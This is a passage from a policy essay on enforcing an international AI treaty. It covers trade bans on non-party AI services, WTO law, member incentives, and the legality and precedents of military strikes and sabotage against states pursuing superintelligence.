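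Trager and colleagues also propose letting the organisation make enforcement of the import ban a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to let others impose costly punishments, but under this rule a country that stopped enforcing the ban would risk losing access to members' markets.

In an article about Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, MIRI proposes a simpler ban on importing AI services from non-parties. MIRI worries that companies outside the agreement could save money on safety and monitoring and undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their governments not to join. Article XII of the draft lists trade restrictions among the steps that should normally come before force, once there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The import ban would apply much earlier, to any non-party that sells AI services.

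The two plans would also leave members with different products, because Trager and colleagues would license large training runs that the MIRI draft would prohibit. Under the MIRI draft, an outsider's models could become much better than any that members were allowed to train, giving customers a growing reason to evade the ban. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the reason to evade the ban weakened as substitutes for the banned chemicals became cheap.

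### What a regulator would have to check

| What the outsider supplies | What a regulator would check | Main way around the check |
|---|---|---|
| A model served over the internet | Who runs the service and where they trained the model | Foreign connections and resellers |
| Open weights | Which model a company is running | Renaming or retraining the model |
| A product with AI inside | The manufacturer's software records | False declarations |
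| Goods designed with AI | How the designers worked | Keeping no record of the AI |

Governments have the most control over hosted services. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot app disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy, and Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea halted new downloads in February and let them resume in April, after the company revised its privacy terms. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices.

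Determined users can get around such blocks. When ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. China blocks foreign chatbots more thoroughly, but with a national internet filter that few democracies would accept. A market restriction can still work despite some evasion, because it is meant to reduce the outsider's revenue. Large businesses sign contracts and undergo audits, so they would find it harder than a student would to buy a banned service.

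Open weights are much harder to control. Italy's order did not stop anyone from downloading DeepSeek's models, and a ban on free downloads would cost the developer little revenue. Other companies also build such models into their own services. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A regulator could learn this only from Airbnb or by inspecting its systems. Comparing a suspect model's weights with those of known models would help identify it, but not if a company had trained a new model on the foreign model's answers.

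The nearest precedent for AI inside physical products is an American rule from January 2025 on internet-connected cars. It bars certain Chinese and Russian software from model year 2027 and requires manufacturers and importers to declare that they comply. A regulator can audit these declarations and fine the companies responsible for them. But the rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it and kept the changes private. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would let in many of the models that the parties wanted to exclude.

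Trager and colleagues would go further and cover any AI used in developing a product. The Montreal Protocol included a similar option to ban goods made with CFCs, but the parties dropped it as unenforceable. AI use would be even harder to detect, because a circuit board designed with a foreign model contains no residue to test for.

Trager and colleagues point to audits that follow certified timber from the forest to the shop. An auditor can count logs at each sale, but the use of a foreign model is harder to trace because an engineer can consult one from a laptop at any time. Threatening to ban products made with the help of foreign models might still be useful, as a similar threat seems to have been with South Korea under the Montreal Protocol. But governments that remember how the protocol's parties abandoned theirs may not believe a second threat. A ban on hosted services and on models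 inside products would be narrower but much easier to defend and enforce.

### Counting markets instead of members

Barrett's tipping argument holds that a trade ban attracts outsiders once enough countries apply it. For AI, the members' share of the market matters more than their number. Suppose a small outsider could earn E from selling AI abroad, joining would cost it C, and members control a share s of its foreign market. Staying out loses it sE, so joining pays when

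s > C/E.

If E is 20 and C is 6, members need more than 30 per cent of the market. The shares below are invented, and the European Union counts as one member.

| Members | Number | Share of the market | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty small economies | 40 | 20% | No |
| United States | 1 | 40% | Yes |
| China and the European Union | 2 | 40% | Yes |
| United States and China | 2 | 60% | Yes |

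One large member does more to close AI markets to non-parties than forty small ones, so an agreement should start the ban only once its members hold a set share of the market. The Montreal Protocol's threshold similarly counted consumption as well as members.

The ban is also fragile because it relies on a few markets. If the United States and 20 of the small economies belong, they control 50 per cent of the market. If the United States leaves, their share falls to 10 per cent, and the remaining members would be better off outside. Trager and colleagues expect this danger to be greatest when certification requires enforcement, and warn that the exit of one key market could set off a cascade of exits.

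Under the formula, a market restriction cannot work if joining would cost a government more than all its foreign AI sales are worth. C/E is then greater than 1, and even a ban by every other country would not persuade it to join.

### A small economy, China or the United States outside

Closing markets is most likely to work against a small economy with an AI export industry, because nearly all the industry's customers are abroad. A small country that hosts a secretive laboratory, however, may have no AI exports to lose, since the laboratory's backers might be content to earn nothing until they had built something extremely powerful.

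Military projects also do not need foreign customers, and Trager and colleagues exclude them from their plan. The European Union's AI Act likewise excludes systems sold solely for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that similar exclusions recur across its sample. A coalition that based its market rules on existing AI laws would therefore fail to cover some of the projects it should fear most.

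If China stayed outside the agreement, its companies would keep a huge home market. Many of their best models also earn little directly from foreign users because the weights are free. A ban on Chinese AI in member markets would hurt Chinese cloud companies and makers of cars and electronics more than model developers. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Barrett and Dannenberg think this kind of retaliation can defeat broad trade penalties.

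The United States would be harder still to pressure, because members would have to give up many of the strongest AI services, which their own companies use. The country has also shown it will punish others for digital rules it dislikes. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In August he threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies. A coalition without the United States would need to be large and very alarmed to keep a ban in place under such pressure.

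The EU AI Act is modest evidence that a large market can influence foreign developers. It applies to companies anywhere that place a model on the EU market, and to some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act, although Meta refused. But the Act mainly requires documentation, testing and risk management. Companies that accept those requirements to keep European customers might still refuse to stop training larger models, and their governments might support them.

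### Services trade and security exceptions

Access to a hosted model is a service, so the main trade treaty that applies is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). It generally requires a WTO member to treat all members' services alike, but the duty to open a market applies only to the sectors a country has listed. Few governments had AI in mind when they wrote their lists in the 1990s. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty but think WTO rulings on newer technologies support applying those commitments to AI.

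The closest case is Antigua and Barbuda's challenge to American laws that shut out its gambling websites. In 2005, the WTO's appeals body ruled that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero, which broke an American trade commitment. The United States could argue that the ban protected public morals, but it had not shown that it treated domestic and foreign companies alike in online betting on horse races. An AI coalition would have the same weakness if it banned outsiders' models because of how they were trained but let its own companies sell models trained the same way.

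The GATS also allows measures necessary to protect life or health. WTO judges decide what is "necessary" by weighing the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI controls to pass this test if they are effective. Open weights are easy to copy, which makes that condition harder to meet. The coalition would have a stronger case on alternatives, because no safety test is yet reliable enough to replace a ban.

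A government could instead invoke the security exception, which lets it take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests. Like the NPT's withdrawal clause, this wording seems to leave the decision to the state. The United States reads it that way, but WTO panels since 2019 have held that they may check whether the stated conditions exist, such as war or another emergency in international relations. A permanent ban on AI from a peaceful non-party might not qualify. A binding UN Security Council resolution would give the ban a firmer legal basis, but the United States or China could veto it.

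Retaliation would probably worry governments more than a WTO case. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. Winning may not help a small country much. When Antigua won a case over access to the US gambling market, arbitrators let it retaliate by only $21 million a year, and the United States did not open the market.

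### What members would receive

Rewards can bring in countries that have little AI to export. MIRI suggests offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, technical help, and shared monitoring costs. It notes that these costs are heaviest for small countries, which have fewer intelligence resources. Under Article III of the draft, only Executive Council members would pay into the coalition's regular budget, so a small country could join without contributing to it. Parties could also continue safe, specialised work such as medical diagnosis.

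Trager and colleagues would have their organisation inspect companies for governments that could not afford their own regulator, though the home government would still impose any penalties. Aviation again offers a precedent. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

The promise of shared computing is much vaguer. MIRI's summary of the draft's fifteen articles includes no duty to provide it, and Article XIII gives parties no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Before signing, a small country would be wise to ask for a stated amount of computing power for a stated period.

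Critics can object that rewards spread the capability the agreement is meant to contain, as Fuhrmann found with peaceful nuclear assistance. Engineers who learn to run large clusters could later work on a forbidden project. The coalition could reduce this risk by letting members use existing models remotely without giving them the weights or the chips, though the host would still have to watch for distillation. Inspectors could also carry secrets between countries. Trager and colleagues would reduce that risk by leaving the inspection of leading companies to their home governments.

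Remote access creates a different problem, because the host can cut it off. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the continued enforcement of benefit-sharing promises as one of the main hurdles for AI agreements. In the earlier example, a reward worth 3 halves the cost of joining and lowers the required market share from 30 to 15 per cent, so the forty small economies would be enough. If a government sees a 50 per cent chance of losing the reward, the reward is worth only 1.5 to it. The required share then rises to 22.5 per cent, and the forty economies are no longer enough.

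Rewards that a founder cannot withdraw attract members better, but they also leave members with more capability of their own. A coalition could limit this risk by placing a small, inspected cluster in each member country and providing any additional computing power remotely under long contracts. A cluster of 100 H100s could run existing models for a few hospitals or universities but would be too small for a quick breakout.

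## Using force against a state that stays out or leaves

Market bans and rewards can influence a government only if it wants something from the members more than it wants superintelligence. For governments that don't, Article XII of the MIRI draft permits "Protective Actions": cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The article covers both parties and states that never joined, and Article XV extends it to former parties.

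### What Article XII permits

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | Any party, alone and without prior approval |
| On what evidence? | "Credible evidence" that a state or other group is pursuing superintelligence, or is about to |
| What should come first? | Measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency |
| What limits apply? | The action must be necessary and proportionate and spare civilians "wherever practical", and it may not serve regime change, annexation or the taking of resources |
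| What must the attacker publish? | Its purpose, its targets, its conditions for stopping and a promise to stop once they are met |
| When must it stop? | When the coalition certifies that the work has ended, inspectors verify that the chips are gone, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed |
| Who reviews the action? | The Executive Council, afterwards |

Article XII does not define credible evidence, so the attacking state is the first to judge whether its own evidence qualifies. If the council later finds that the attack was unnecessary or excessive, it can call for sanctions or make the attacker give up AI hardware. But the council decides by consensus, so a founder that misused Article XII could veto the finding. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has a better check, in which a 15-member council reviews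 each action by majority vote and reports to all the parties.

The wording also fits states that never joined badly, because it permits action against work done "in violation of" the draft's articles, which such states cannot violate.

### The case for a last resort

Scher and colleagues start from the claim that superintelligence would endanger every country, wherever it was built. Experts dispute how likely that is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest thought the chance was lower or did not say. A government that also put the chance below 10 per cent would probably regard a strike on its data centre as aggression.

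The argument then holds that gentler measures may fail or take too long. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, and 10,000 chips could exceed the draft's training limit in three days. But training this fast also leaves less time to find out what a project is for. From outside, a cluster training a dangerous model may look just like one training a medical model.

The earlier version deals with this by presuming that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes a case much easier to prove, but a non-party that merely repeated DeepSeek-V3's 2024 training run would meet the test. Governments also make mistakes about secret programmes. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that it no longer had.

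Even good evidence would be of little use against a nuclear-armed state, which could answer a strike with one of its own. How much of that risk a government should accept depends on how dangerous it thinks the AI project is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe caused by superintelligence would cost 1,000 units and a nuclear war 300, and that a strike has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the strike prevents an expected loss of

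0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50.

It is then worth making only if the chance that it starts a nuclear war is below 50 ÷ 300, or about 17 per cent. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent should accept no more than a 1.7 per cent risk of war. The United States and China could therefore make the same calculation about the same project and reach opposite decisions.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could simply not mention the use of force, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to include it because a clear threat deters better and because the text can then limit how states use force. States do attack without a treaty's permission, so rules on targets and on when to stop could do some good. However, under Article XII the parties also promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets its conditions. That makes attacking less risky and would give a government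 that wanted to cripple a commercial rival a ready justification.

Negotiators could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring a state to show its evidence to an independent panel before attacking, unless a training run was about to finish. They could also bar the attacker from voting in the review.

### Self-defence before an attack

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to keep the peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51, arguing that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action.

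Lawyers disagree about whether a state may defend itself before anyone has attacked. Some read Article 51 literally and say it may not. Others accept a narrow right that they trace to 1837, when British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American territory. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for such an act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The UN panel that studied NPT withdrawal in 2004 similarly thought a state could act against an imminent attack but should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

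Training an AI model does not fit easily into either reading. It is not an armed attack, and the developer may intend no harm. Supporters of Article XII could answer that "imminent" should mean the last chance to act, since nobody could defend themselves against a superintelligence once it existed. Some governments have argued this way about terrorism. But the same reasoning would let a state bomb almost any weapons programme it expected to fear later. The International Court of Justice rejected a similarly broad view in 2005, when it held that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its terms.

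An AI treaty could not settle whether such force is lawful, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties. A party might be said to have consented in advance to an attack on its territory, although lawyers dispute whether such consent is valid and whether a state can revoke it. A state that never joined has not given even that consent. Against a small holdout, the safer legal course would be a Security Council resolution, which the founders could obtain if Russia, Britain and France did not veto it and enough other members voted for it.

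### Iraq's reactor in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Israel claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack but did not punish Israel.

Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq lost its most obvious route to plutonium and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack and began a secret one because of it. The attack did force Iraq onto a slower path, uranium enrichment, but by 1991 the country was close to being able to build a bomb.

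The strike therefore seems to have delayed one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined and more secretive. Because of that secrecy, inspectors missed the new programme until Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Nobody can know whether Saddam Hussein would have sought a bomb anyway.

A later case gives more support for using force. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret nuclear reactor, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria had depended on North Korean help, and civil war began there soon afterwards, so the strike may have had little to do with Syria's failure to rebuild.

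### The strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) recounts, and the United States joined the attacks nine days later.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated", a leaked early U.S. intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

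The uranium is a bigger problem. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, which could supply as many as ten bombs. The agency has been unable to check the stockpile since the strikes. According to Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, it believes more than 200 kilograms survived in tunnels at Isfahan and at Natanz. Other governments don't know how much uranium Iran still has or whether it has hidden centrifuges, so they can no longer calculate its breakout time confidently.

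The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the war that followed also hit nuclear sites. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum meant to end the fighting, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to return. The ceasefire collapsed in July. In August Iran's atomic energy chief said that inspectors could not enter damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

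On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions. Murphy reports that, as of mid-November, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

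Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes as a precedent for Article XII, but they are also a precedent for what can go wrong. Within nine months of the strikes, which hit a few sites in Iran, a war began. Its opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, and American aims included regime change, which Article XII forbids. By November the US Department of Defense put its own military costs at $48.3 billion. Iran also retaliated against third countries, and in March it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

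Large data centres sit above ground and need a great deal of power and cooling, so they would be easier to destroy than Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain. But timing would matter more than it did with centrifuges. Bombing a data centre may stop a training run that is still under way, but once the run ends, the developer may have copied the model elsewhere. The developer could also respond by splitting its chips among sites too small to find reliably.

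### Why nobody attacked North Korea

North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, and no country attacked it. The United States had considered bombing its plutonium facilities in 1994 but expected a war that would devastate South Korea, whose capital was within range of North Korean artillery. After 2006 North Korea also had nuclear weapons.

| State | Position under the NPT | Did anyone attack? | What followed |
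|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Party, with the reactor under safeguards | Yes | A secret programme, but no bomb |
| North Korea, 2003 | Had announced its withdrawal | No | A nuclear test in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Party with an undeclared site | Yes | No known replacement |
| Iran, 2025 | Party, found in breach | Yes | Uranium unaccounted for and a wider war |

Three of these states were attacked while they were treaty members, and the fourth was not attacked after it left. The ability to retaliate seems to have mattered far more than treaty status. Other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors helps an enemy choose targets and that a country should acquire the ability to retaliate before leaving. Iran has threatened to withdraw but has so far remained a member.

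Article XII would probably work in the same uneven way, because the founders could strike a small country with one large data centre but could hardly strike Russia or each other.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers could restrain each other without a treaty, through what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and no state would try because each would expect this response. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes the idea as an analogue of nuclear mutual assured destruction.

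The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference in training runs, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such a standoff already exists in rough form, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. To make it more stable, they propose that states agree on the steps of escalation and build data centres far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state would have to act before the danger appeared, based on its guess about how close a rival was. Waiting too long would make the threat useless, and acting too early might start a war over an ordinary product. Developers could also hide or disperse their chips to protect themselves, which would make rivals more nervous still.

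MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that deterrence would fail because some powerful people believe they can win the race, so members would have to make unsafe superintelligence impossible to build. This is hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' view that deterrence is central to their draft. The two positions are compatible only if deterrence stops most governments and the coalition attacks the rest, in which case the poor results in Iraq and Iran become highly relevant. MIRI also concedes that critics could reasonably doubt whether the threat is clear or can be defeated.

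Other critics would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand rivals' AI-enabled military power without trying to control how fast AI develops. That seems sensible if the main danger is a stronger enemy, but it offers little protection if, as MIRI believes, nobody could control the AI that the enemy had built.

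### Does the right to leave still mean anything?

The MIRI draft does not permit an attack on a state just for withdrawing, because the test of credible evidence still applies. A state that left because it disliked the inspections, the research controls or the founders' power to amend the treaty would in principle be safe from attack.

In practice, a state that left the treaty would be much less safe. It would lose the inspectors who could vouch for it, so others would rely more on intelligence and suspicion. It could no longer use the treaty's dispute procedure to complain of an unjustified attack, and the remaining parties would have promised not to retaliate for a justified one. It would also have given up its large chip clusters when it left. A nuclear-armed founder could use its right to leave because nobody would dare attack it, but the right would be of very little use to a small country.

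The threat of force could also distort the decision to join. In the earlier example of an agreement without an exit right, joining was worth −5 at a 30 per cent chance of breakout, and staying out was worth 0, so the state refused. If staying out carried a 10 per cent chance of a strike, and the state valued a strike at −60, staying out would be worth −6 and the state would join. But Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state's consent was obtained by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter, so a government that joined out of fear could later argue that it had never been bound.

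Drafters could preserve more of the right to withdraw by stating that withdrawal is not evidence of a dangerous project. They could also have the parties promise not to attack a former party that kept admitting inspectors, unless those inspectors found forbidden work. A state that left for an honest reason would then have a way to prove it, though a founding party that distrusted the inspectors might still decide to attack on its own.
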